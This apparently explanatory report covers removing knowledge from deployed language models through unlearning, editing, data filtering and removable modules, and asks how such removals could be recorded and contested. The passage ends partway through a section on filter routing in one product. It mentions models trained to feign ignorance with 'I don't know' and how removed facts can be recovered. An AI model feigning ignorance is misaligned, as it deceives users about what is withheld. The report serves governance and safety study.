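# Recording, reviewing and contesting the removal of knowledge from deployed AI models

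## What it means to remove knowledge from a model

Removing knowledge from an AI model means deliberately changing it so that it stops giving some piece of information, such as a private person's address, the text of a novel, a recipe for a toxin or an outdated fact. Companies that run large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do this in several ways, and in most cases they don't have to tell anyone. Archives and government records offices, which have long destroyed much of the material they receive, have developed rules about who may authorize the destruction and what trace of it must remain. Hardly any published work applies these rules to AI models, so the comparison is mostly an inference. It is also imperfect, because a fact in a language model is not a separate object with a location, as a record is.

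### How a model holds a fact

A language model is a network of small processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training usually begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, so developers are reluctant to repeat it. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material, such as answers that human raters preferred. Developers also save checkpoints, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes as intermediate values of the weights saved at regular steps. A developer can go back to any checkpoint it has kept.

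Deployment gives the public access to a model, usually through a website or a programming interface. People then use the model as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. A developer who wants the system to stop giving an answer can change either the model or the software around it.

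*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can remove an item from the training data as they would from a database, but once training has turned that item into weights, nobody can cleanly find it and cut it out. Nicoletta Kolpakov, a lawyer at the Cirrus Institute for AI and Data Governance, writes in *The AI right to unlearn* that a model, unlike a spreadsheet, has no "row 42" to delete.

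In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave two small open models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". A model processes text in a stack of layers, and they looked for the smallest set of layers that Merkel's name has to pass through for the model to answer "German". They skipped layers, filling the gaps with the signals that the same model produces for Bill Gates (whose mother tongue is English), and checked whether the model still answered "German". For most facts, the name had to pass through several layers, often with unneeded ones in between. Most facts also had at least one backup route through a different set of layers, usually deeper and longer, so damaging the normal route need not remove the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already found that the layer where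 a fact appears to be stored is a poor guide to the layer where changing it works best.

Whether a model can give a fact also depends on the format of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked models for the same facts in several formats, including open questions, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements. If a model kept one copy of each fact, it should be able to give a fact it knew in one format in every other format it was generally competent at. For one model they followed through training, this failed in 47.9 percent of cases. They then searched other models for small groups of components that the model needed to give a single fact in a single format. In a test on countries' official languages, switching off such a group cut accuracy for that fact and format by between 29 and 89 percent. Accuracy for the same fact in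 other formats, and for other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. They warn that unlearning aimed at one question format may leave the others intact. All of this evidence comes from fairly simple facts in models small enough for academics to analyse in detail, and it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the largest commercial models are similar.

### Never learned, erased, suppressed or blocked

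Suppose someone asks a chatbot who wrote a certain pamphlet and it replies that it doesn't know. The simplest explanation is that the model never learned the answer, because the pamphlet was missing from the training data or appeared too rarely in it. Such a gap can be deliberate, since developers filter training data, sometimes to keep dangerous material out. If a model trained on filtered data replaces an older one, the public loses access to answers the older model could give, even though nobody has altered a trained model.

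Another possibility is that the model did learn the answer and the developer has erased it from the weights. The strict test for this is exact retraining, which means training again from the same starting point without the material in question. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines the test formally. The forget set is the data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Training involves chance, so the same data yields a slightly different model each time, and the test has to compare probability distributions. P is the distribution of models that the unlearning procedure produces, and Q is the distribution that retraining on the retain set alone produces. Unlearning is exact if P and Q are the same, and approximate if Dist(P, Q) ≤ τ, where Dist is a chosen measure of distance and τ is the tolerance. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word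 "unlearning" for procedures that aim at this standard. Most people use it more loosely, for any change to a trained model meant to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data or learned a certain subject.

Suppression, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in the weights and only makes the model unlikely to produce it. According to Bogen and colleagues, most of what researchers call unlearning in generative AI is suppression. It is cheaper than retraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will never produce the knowledge again.

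Finally, something may block the answer before it reaches the user. A developer can train a model to refuse certain questions, or leave the model unchanged and add a filter that screens what users type and what the model returns. A user who reads "I can't help with that" can at least tell that something is being withheld. But developers can also train a model to reply "I don't know", which Yoon and colleagues list as a common technique, and then the user can't tell refusal from ignorance. Yoon and colleagues concede that the line between suppression and trained refusal is blurry.

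Here, "removal" means any deliberate change that makes a model stop providing certain knowledge, whether that knowledge is erased or only withheld. Bogen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for removing the influence of training data. A filter fits the broader definition poorly because it leaves the model unchanged, although the effect is the same for the user.

A model's answers mostly don't show whether it lacks a fact or holds it but fails to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer several differently worded questions about it, including reversed ones. (A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band first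 played at that club.) GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models when the paper came out, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But without step-by-step reasoning before answering, they could not recall 25 to 33 percent, even though nobody had removed those facts. Because ordinary models often fail to produce facts they hold, a missing answer is weak evidence that a fact has been removed.

A model can combine what remains into something close to what a developer removed, so such output doesn't prove that the developer skipped the removal. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator, CommonCanvas, that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its only training pictures of him came from people's personal photographs.

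### Why developers remove knowledge

Privacy is the oldest reason in the research literature for removing knowledge from a model. Someone may find that a chatbot gives out their home address and ask the company to delete it, perhaps relying on Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten". Machine learning researchers often read that article as applying to trained models, though Bogen and colleagues note that this is still disputed. Copyright comes up almost as often. A novelist may discover that the company trained a model on a pirated copy of their book and want the book's influence on the model removed. A developer may also decide that a model should not be able to explain how to design a new virus, even if the explanation comes from a published paper. Another reason is to correct errors, such as when a model still names a minister who left office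 last year as the current one. Developers can correct these with knowledge editing, which changes a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact.

Of the reasons for removing knowledge, the technical literature covers political and commercial pressure least. A government might let a chatbot into its market only if the chatbot stops describing a certain massacre, or a large customer might want an old product recall forgotten. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists privacy, copyright, efficiency and ethics as the concerns behind the field. Yoon and colleagues mention "product-policy requirements", which could cover nearly anything a company might want. The philosopher Luciano Floridi comes closer to the subject in *Machine Unlearning* (2023), which describes a "delete culture" in which people make information unavailable because they find it undesirable,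 even though it is in principle legal.

The same techniques can serve all of these purposes, and the result looks the same to users, but different people might want to object. If a company removes someone's address from a model at that person's request, few others will miss it. Removing knowledge of a massacre at a government's request deprives the whole public of that information, and neither the government nor the company has much reason to mention it.

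### Why nobody may notice

Most people use a model through a website or an app, while its weights stay on the company's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers keep updating models after deployment, often by more fine-tuning. An update can change the weights that produce the answers without changing the web address or the product name. If the company then withdraws the old version, the only outside evidence of what it used to answer is whatever users happened to save. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them and their developers cannot recall them. Earlier versions remain on other people's machines, so someone can run old and new versions side by side.

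*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) points out that users without privileged access cannot tell whether a company has unlearned their data, which leaves the company free to ignore their deletion requests. Someone who would have opposed a removal is probably even worse off, because they made no request and have no particular reason to check whether anything was removed.

### What records offices do, and the question for AI

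In records offices, appraisal is the judgment of which records have lasting value and which may be destroyed. The Society of American Archivists stresses that this value is archival and unrelated to market price. InterPARES, a research project on electronic records, gives the usual outcomes as continued preservation or destruction. Removing knowledge from a model seems to call for a similar judgment, which somebody at the company has to make. For instance, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to "forget" bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or much of the relevant chemistry as well.

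A retention schedule is an approved list stating how long an office keeps each kind of record, why, and what happens to it afterwards. The Society of American Archivists' *retention schedule* entry notes that these lists usually work by series, so that staff don't have to decide on each document separately. A disposal authority is the formal permission required to destroy a record. It can cover a single batch or, as the Society's *disposition authority* entry explains, apply routinely through a schedule. For US federal records, the permission usually comes from the Archivist, and the National Archives' *Disposal of Records (44 U.S.C. Chapter 33)* requires public notice and a chance to comment first.

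The NSW Government in Australia describes a disposal log as a lasting list of which records an office destroyed, when, how and under what authority. Washington State Archives' *Documenting the Destruction of Public Records* (2024) strongly recommends keeping a log but says state law doesn't require one. In Britain, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Code of Practice on the management of records* (2021) says public authorities must be able to explain why they no longer hold a piece of information.

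No comparable duty covers most removals from AI models. To review a removal and challenge it, someone outside the company would at least need to know that it had happened. A "removal record" would help more. It would state what the company removed, why, how and who did it, and include the test results and a way to contest the decision.

People could take any of four views on how companies should account for removing knowledge from a model. The first is that companies should record removals much as public bodies record the destruction of their files, with a stated reason, a named authority and a lasting log. The second is that removals should stay confidential, because an entry describing what was removed can lead readers to the private or dangerous material. The third is that existing law already provides enough accountability and a new register would add little. The fourth is that a company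 must prove a removal, since a record can be complete and properly signed while the knowledge remains in the weights.

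## How unlearning and editing change a model

A company can fill in a removal record only from what it still holds after the removal, which depends largely on the method it used. It can train a finished model a little further until the model stops giving certain knowledge, or rewrite a few weights directly. It can also plan ahead by leaving material out of the training data or confining it to an easily deleted part of the network. Most of the basic techniques date from before 2025, and researchers now use them mainly as baselines and starting points. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compares eleven unlearning methods, including the older ones.

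### Gradient ascent

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the answer y after the prompt x. Ordinary training measures the loss, −log π_θ(y|x), which is small when the model found the right answer likely (0.1 at a probability of 0.9) and large when it didn't (4.6 at a probability of 0.01). The training algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a procedure known as gradient descent. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, so each step makes those texts less likely. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write it, the developer minimizes

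L_GA = E_F[log π_θ(y|x)]

where E_F is the average over the forget set. Training on these texts lowered their loss in the first place, so raising it again should roughly undo that training.

Used alone, gradient ascent ruins the model. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the procedure can always gain by making a text even less likely, and its steps don't shrink once the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. Developers therefore combine ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set:

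L = E_F[log π_θ(y|x)] − λ·E_R[log π_θ(y|x)]

Here E_R is the average over the retain set, and λ sets how much the retained texts count. Some versions replace the second term with a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers on the retain set. Others change the first term and train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set.

The retain term helps, but the model can still collapse. Zhang and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step, with or without the retain term, and then got much worse. The best moment to stop varied from case to case, and they found no pattern. Somebody at the company therefore has to judge when the model has forgotten enough, and a useful record would include who made that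 judgment and what test they used.

The company can build such a record from the forget set, the retain set, the value of λ, the number of steps and any checkpoints it saved during the run. The forget set is the most direct evidence of what the company meant to remove, but it may also be the material that somebody wanted deleted.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to stop the collapse. They started from a common way of fine-tuning chatbots, in which the developer supplies pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the better one. NPO keeps only the worse answer of each pair, and the forget set supplies it. The loss is

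L_NPO = (2/β)·E_F[log(1 + (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β)]

where π_ref is the original model and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As the new model's probability for a text approaches zero, the expression inside the logarithm approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero, so there is a floor.

The effect is easiest to see in the size of the steps. Each forget example pushes on the weights just as it would in gradient ascent, except that NPO multiplies the push by

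2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start the two models are identical and the multiplier is 1. If the model's probability for some text falls to a hundredth of its original value, the multiplier with β = 1 drops to about 0.02, so that text hardly affects the weights any more. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is still about 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

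To test NPO on a language model, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model, on all the invented authors. They then trained a comparison model on the retain set alone and used a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model behaved differently from it. When 10 percent of the authors were to be forgotten, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed and stayed largely useful. After some tuning, it also passed at 50 and 90 percent. Passing meant a p-value above 0.05, which shows only that the test didn't detect a difference, not that the two models are the same.

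NPO leaves the same files as gradient ascent, plus the original checkpoint, which it needs to compute the original model's probabilities. A company that has used NPO could therefore compare its model before and after unlearning, provided it kept that checkpoint.

### Scrambling the internal signals

Gradient ascent and NPO both work on the model's answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on its activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it together with a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. An early version compared the activations for "You are a novice at" some subject with those for "You are an expert at" it, and pushed the model toward the novice. The version that researchers use now pushes toward a random direction instead. Its loss has two parts:

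L_forget = E_F‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖²

L_retain = E_R‖M_θ(x) − M_0(x)‖²

M_θ(x) denotes the activations of the model being changed, at one chosen layer, and M_0(x) denotes those of the original model. The random direction is u, and c sets how far training pushes the activations in that direction. The developer minimizes L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the weight of L_retain relative to L_forget, and changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. When the changed model processes a text on the forbidden subject, the remaining layers receive something close to noise. On ordinary text, they should receive nearly the same activations as before.

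The unlearning method RMU uses a collection of documents, called a forget set, rather than a list of facts to remove. For biology, the forget set was papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and for cybersecurity it was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The aim was for the model to lose the whole subject, including points that none of the documents mention. A record of such a removal could name the collection, but it couldn't list every question the model will no longer answer, because the company doesn't know them all.

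RMU's developers had gathered harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia text, since related texts risked teaching the model the hazardous material again. As a result, nothing in the loss specifically protects ordinary virology, and the model's virology score fell sharply. Someone contesting this kind of removal would learn more from the retain set than from the removal's stated purpose.

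The changed weights are much less informative. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that model weights aren't interpretable by default, and neither are the changes RMU makes to them. Even if a company filed the exact difference between the old and new weights, a reviewer couldn't tell from it which subject had been removed.

Newer methods choose their targets more finely. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU-style methods for disturbing activations without regard to what they encode. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates activations into a long list of "features", of which only a few are active at any time. People can often put a name to a feature, such as viral infection. CRISP works through the following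 steps:

1. It counts how often each feature is active on the target texts and on the retain texts, and keeps the features with the largest difference.
2. It adds up how strongly each remaining feature responds to the two sets, and drops those whose ratio is below a threshold.
3. It fine-tunes the model to weaken the selected features on the target texts, while holding activations on the retain texts close to the original.

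A CRISP run produces a list of the suppressed features, which a reviewer could read more easily than a weight difference. The feature labels are interpretations, so a feature labelled "viral infection" may also respond to something else. CRISP also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model being edited. Ashuach and colleagues tested it on two small open models that already had sparse autoencoders.

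### Rewriting one fact

Knowledge editing doesn't need a long training run. Most later work builds on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats one table of weights in a middle layer, W, as a kind of lookup table. It takes in a list of numbers representing a subject (the key) and returns a list representing what the model retrieves about that subject (the value). One example edit makes a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

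The editor first needs the key for "Space Needle", k*. They put 50 short random openings in front of the name, run the model on each and average the numbers that enter W at the end of the name. Next they search for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it comes out of the layer. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats it as a building. Finally they change the weights:

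W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the table now gives. C summarizes the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produces. The edited table changes the values for the sampled keys less, in total squared error, than any other table that turns k* into exactly v*. The change is "rank one", meaning that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

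In a two-by-two example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, [[1,0],[0,1]], so each key initially returns itself as its value. The editor wants the key k* = (1,0) to return v* = (0,2) instead.

- The gap v* − Wk* is (0,2) − (1,0) = (−1,2). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1,2).
- Multiplying Λ by the row (1,0) gives [[−1,0],[2,0]].
- Adding this to W gives W' = [[0,0],[2,1]].

The key (1,0) now gives (0,2), as intended, and the key (0,1) still gives (0,1). But suppose a related subject has the key (0.6,0.8), which overlaps with the edited key. Before the edit it gave (0.6,0.8), and now it gives (0,2), the value the editor meant for the other subject.

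The editor uses C to limit this kind of damage. Suppose the editor computes C from the two keys (1,0) and (0.6,0.8), which gives C = [[1.36,0.48],[0.48,0.64]]. The row C⁻¹k* is then (1,−0.75) and the edited table is W' = [[0,0.75],[2,−0.5]]. The target key still gives (0,2), and the related key now keeps its old value of (0.6,0.8). But the key (0,1), which was missing from the sample, now gives (0.75,−0.5). A real table has thousands of rows and columns, but it stores facts about far more subjects than that, so an editor can't protect all of them. Which keys C protects depends on the text used to compute it, so a careful record would name that text.

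ROME is still in use, often with less preparation than in 2022. Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit by disrupting the model's internal signals and finding where restoring them brought back the right answer. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments, skips that step and uses the default layer in the EasyEdit software toolkit. Researchers have also developed successors to ROME, including r-ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes all three in its experiments. Such an edit replaces an answer without necessarily destroying the old one, and Youssef and colleagues could often recover the original answer from the edited weights alone.

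A company that edits a model has a short and unusually exact record of the change, consisting of the subject, the old answer, the new answer, the layer and the two vectors k* and v*. If it also has the weights from before and after the edit, it can subtract one set from the other. In the first example above, the difference is [[−1,0],[2,0]], and both rows are multiples of (1,0), the key of the edited subject. In general the rows are multiples of C⁻¹k*, so an auditor who knows C can recover k* up to scale and compare it with the keys of likely subjects. In principle, the auditor could then check the record against the weights. This is harder when the company has made many edits to the same layer, because the difference is then the sum of all of them.

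### Leaving material out of training

Developers of leading models increasingly filter their training data, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The most detailed public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. First, they had a language model draw up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms was kept, which cleared about 92 percent of the main training data. A second, smaller model then read the rest and estimated how likely each document was to be unsafe. A public health notice that mentions pathogens, for example, might reach this second stage and still be kept. The two-stage filtering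 took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. They also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the main training data and 9.36 percent of the specialized data added near the end of training.

Researchers trained some models from scratch on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without answer options, and their general abilities showed no clear decline. They also resisted learning the missing knowledge when trained further on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. But they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model connected to a search engine may still provide what its developer left out. The models were small and had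 no chatbot training, and the tests used fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

Filtering leaves the clearest rules of any method. The company has the blocklist, the second model, the threshold and a count of the documents it dropped, and it may still have the documents. If it dropped 8 percent of a collection of 200 million documents, a record with a line for each would run to 16 million lines and be useless to a human reader. A record with an entry for each rule would be manageable, much as retention schedules cover whole series of records, but each entry would also need an error rate. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to find. Only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were of that kind, and an outsider might reasonably want to know what the other 56 percent were.

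Filtering usually doesn't leave an earlier version of the same model. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model for comparison, but a company is unlikely to pay for a second full training run just to document what the first model lacks. Exact retraining is also a form of filtering, but it happens after the company has already trained a model on everything, so both versions exist for a time.

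### A part that can be deleted

Filtering depends on correct labels, and it produces one model with one fixed set of gaps. An alternative is to let the model learn a sensitive subject but steer what it learns into a separate group of weights. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a small share of the network for the subject and apply a different rule to each kind of text:

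- Text labelled as belonging to the subject can change only the reserved weights.
- Some of the text labelled as general passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Text without a clear label can change everything.

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They tested this by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the method removed more biology than filtering did, though it took about 6 percent more computing to reach that level. The advantage seems to come from biology articles that the labelling missed, which mostly change the reserved weights too once those weights have begun to specialize in biology.

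Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. The work came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and the method's name is GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. GRAM adds small modules to every layer, one for each sensitive subject, alongside a large core that is always on. The output of a layer is

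h_out = Σ m_i·E_i(h_in)

where E_1 is the core, the other E_i are the modules, and m_i is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result. The core learns from it only some of the time, with a probability that the developer sets. On general text, a random module is sometimes switched on as well, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.

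In the most realistic test, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues compared five of these with models trained separately on filtered data and found them about equally good at keeping and removing knowledge. Virology performance held steady when all four modules were on. When the researchers took the labels off half the training data, GRAM removed much more knowledge than filtering did. With its modules off, the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training, while a filtered model did as well as an ordinary model after 85 percent. The 60 percent figure is far from zero partly because general English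 helps to predict any text.

Deleting a module doesn't necessarily delete everything the model learned about its subject. In the 800-million-weight test, the core learned from about half of the sensitive batches, so it probably kept some of that knowledge. The researchers trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between a model with the knowledge and one without it widened as the models grew. The largest commercial models are much bigger, and nobody yet knows how later chatbot training would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

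If a company did use this method, its records would differ from those of any other method. The labels would show which texts the developer assigned to each subject, and the training settings would show how often the core learned from them. The company would remove knowledge of virology, for example, by switching off the virology module. It could do this for some customers and not others, and could reverse it at any time if it kept a copy of the module. The records would therefore need to include who received which configuration and from what date. The company could also compare the model with and without the knowledge at any time, which filtering doesn't allow.

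### Comparing the model before and after

A company that changes a finished model has both the old and new checkpoints, at least for a while, and can measure how they differ. Tiwary and colleagues propose taking the log-probability that the original model gives each word of an answer, subtracting the one that the unlearned model gives, and averaging the differences. If the original model gave each word of somebody's biography a probability of 0.5 and the new one gives it 0.005, the gap is log 100, or about 4.6. For a text in the retain set, which the company meant to keep, the gap should be close to zero. The measure counts as evidence of a removal if it separates the retain set from the forget set, the texts the company meant to remove.

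The measurement separated forgotten texts from retained ones well for most of the eleven methods, including NPO and RMU. It did worse for plain gradient ascent and two newer methods. Gradient ascent probably damages the model's handling of the retained texts too, so they also show gaps. Tiwary and colleagues then repaired the weak cases with extra training that directly widens the gap, until the original model assigns each forgotten text about 400 times the per-word probability that the new one does. This improves the separation but weakens the measurement as evidence, because a company can train a model to produce the gap. A large gap shows that the model has become much less likely to produce a particular wording, but the knowledge may still be there.

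In the second half of their proposal, the original model writes a draft to keep the answers fluent, and the system rejects the draft if the gap is too large. The original model, with all its knowledge, therefore stays in service behind a filter. A record that described only the unlearned model would mislead readers about what the company runs.

Comparing two checkpoints can also help identify the subject of a change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject. They studied fine-tuning that adds something to a model, so it is only an inference that unlearning leaves equally readable traces. If it does, an internal auditor could test whether the subject named in a record matches the change in the model.

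All of these comparisons require keeping the old checkpoint, which still contains the knowledge the company removed. If the company deletes that checkpoint, it still has its log and training settings, but it can no longer measure what the removal changed.

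## Known removals from models in public use

No large AI developer appears to have announced that it used unlearning or knowledge editing on a model the public can use. Some may have done so without announcing it, but the many papers on these methods show what researchers can do in a laboratory and are not evidence that developers commonly use them. The measures developers disclose are mostly filtering training data, training models to refuse, and blocking or redirecting some requests. They usually name a broad subject and give little further detail.

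### Filtering before training

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the removal of dangerous material from their training data in one sentence. OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, to catch chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. That sentence does not give the filters' criteria or the number of documents they removed.

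A separate OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that the company roughly halved several biology datasets. This is a weak form of removal, since a fact that appears in many documents will probably survive it. OpenAI also trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy stayed below the level the company calls "High" risk. The test covered the finished model as a whole, so measuring the effect of the filtering would require a similar model trained on unfiltered data.

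*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier had scored as harmful. The models were tested on multiple-choice questions from the weapons benchmark that accompanied RMU, on which guessing scores 25 percent. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 percent reduction because the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. An overly strict filter did the most damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

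They also compared several ways of finding harmful documents. Asking a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge each document gave the best results on artificial test documents. But when they added that judgment as a second step in filtering real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. A removal record that gave only a filter's test score could therefore be misleading.

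Chen and colleagues give the threshold they chose but not the number of documents it removed, and they don't say whether Anthropic trained any released model this way. Anthropic's product documents are much vaguer. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods including deduplication and classification". Deduplication means dropping repeated copies, but "classification" could refer to filtering out spam or material on nerve agents. Nearly the same words appear in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, and in the *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September.

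Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "safety filtering in-line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly", without naming a subject. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes filters against websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information, and against known adult sites. These filters are defined by kind of website, so a reader can't work out from them which knowledge the models lack.

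In the European Union, developers now publish summaries of their training data on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company screens out illegal content with keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. The company also reduces personal information and uses a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude. The best place to report a filter on lawful but dangerous biology content would be the form's optional box for other information about data processing, where OpenAI entered "N/A". The summary applies to GPT-6 Astra and all its later releases, and a single summary from Google (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. Readers probably couldn't tell from such a summary if a developer had removed something from one release.

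Stella Biderman, a *Deep Ignorance* researcher, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies avoid revealing details of pre-training for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright. Neither reason has much to do with safety. Biderman said of filtering in particular, "who knows if they do it". *Deep Ignorance* described its blocklist, its classifier and the share of documents removed, so developers can publish at least some detail even when the subject is biological weapons.

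### Changing a model after pre-training

Of these companies, Anthropic has come closest to announcing a targeted removal. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it wrote that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning that it tried to weaken the model's hacking skills more than its other abilities. Anthropic did not name the method, which could have been filtering, unlearning or something else. The announcement also doesn't show whether the attempt worked, because it compares the model's cyber skills with those of Claude Mythos Preview, which was stronger overall and would probably have had better cyber skills even without the attempt.

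Anthropic also put filters on Opus 4.7 that block risky requests, and invited security professionals with legitimate uses to apply to a verification programme. Such a programme can exempt someone from a filter but presumably can't restore a skill that training has weakened, so a professional who gets a poor answer wouldn't know whether the removal or the model's ordinary limits caused it.

In its post on GRAM, a method that confines sensitive knowledge to removable modules, Anthropic writes that companies today limit access to dangerous capabilities through classifiers and refusal training. One reason they don't rely on unlearning, Chen and colleagues suggest, is that existing methods struggle to remove harmful content completely without damaging other abilities. A classifier is also much easier to correct when it blocks too much.

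Disputes over music and books haven't led to an announced case of unlearning either. Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, reports that AI developers like to assure musicians that they can remove a song from a model later. Chris Castle, who runs the site MusicTechPolicy and campaigns for creators, considers that promise close to fiction. Castle warns that a contract to leave a work out of future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten it. The article names no company that has made a released model forget a song.

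Some settlements have led to measures other than removing knowledge from a model. When Warner Music settled with the music generator Suno in November 2025, Suno said it would retire its existing models after launching licensed ones. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors the same year required it to destroy its pirated copies of books, but not to change its models.

### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

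Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but adds filters that detect certain subjects. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer questions on those subjects instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. Users saw a notice when the filters sent a biology or cybersecurity question to Opus 4.8.

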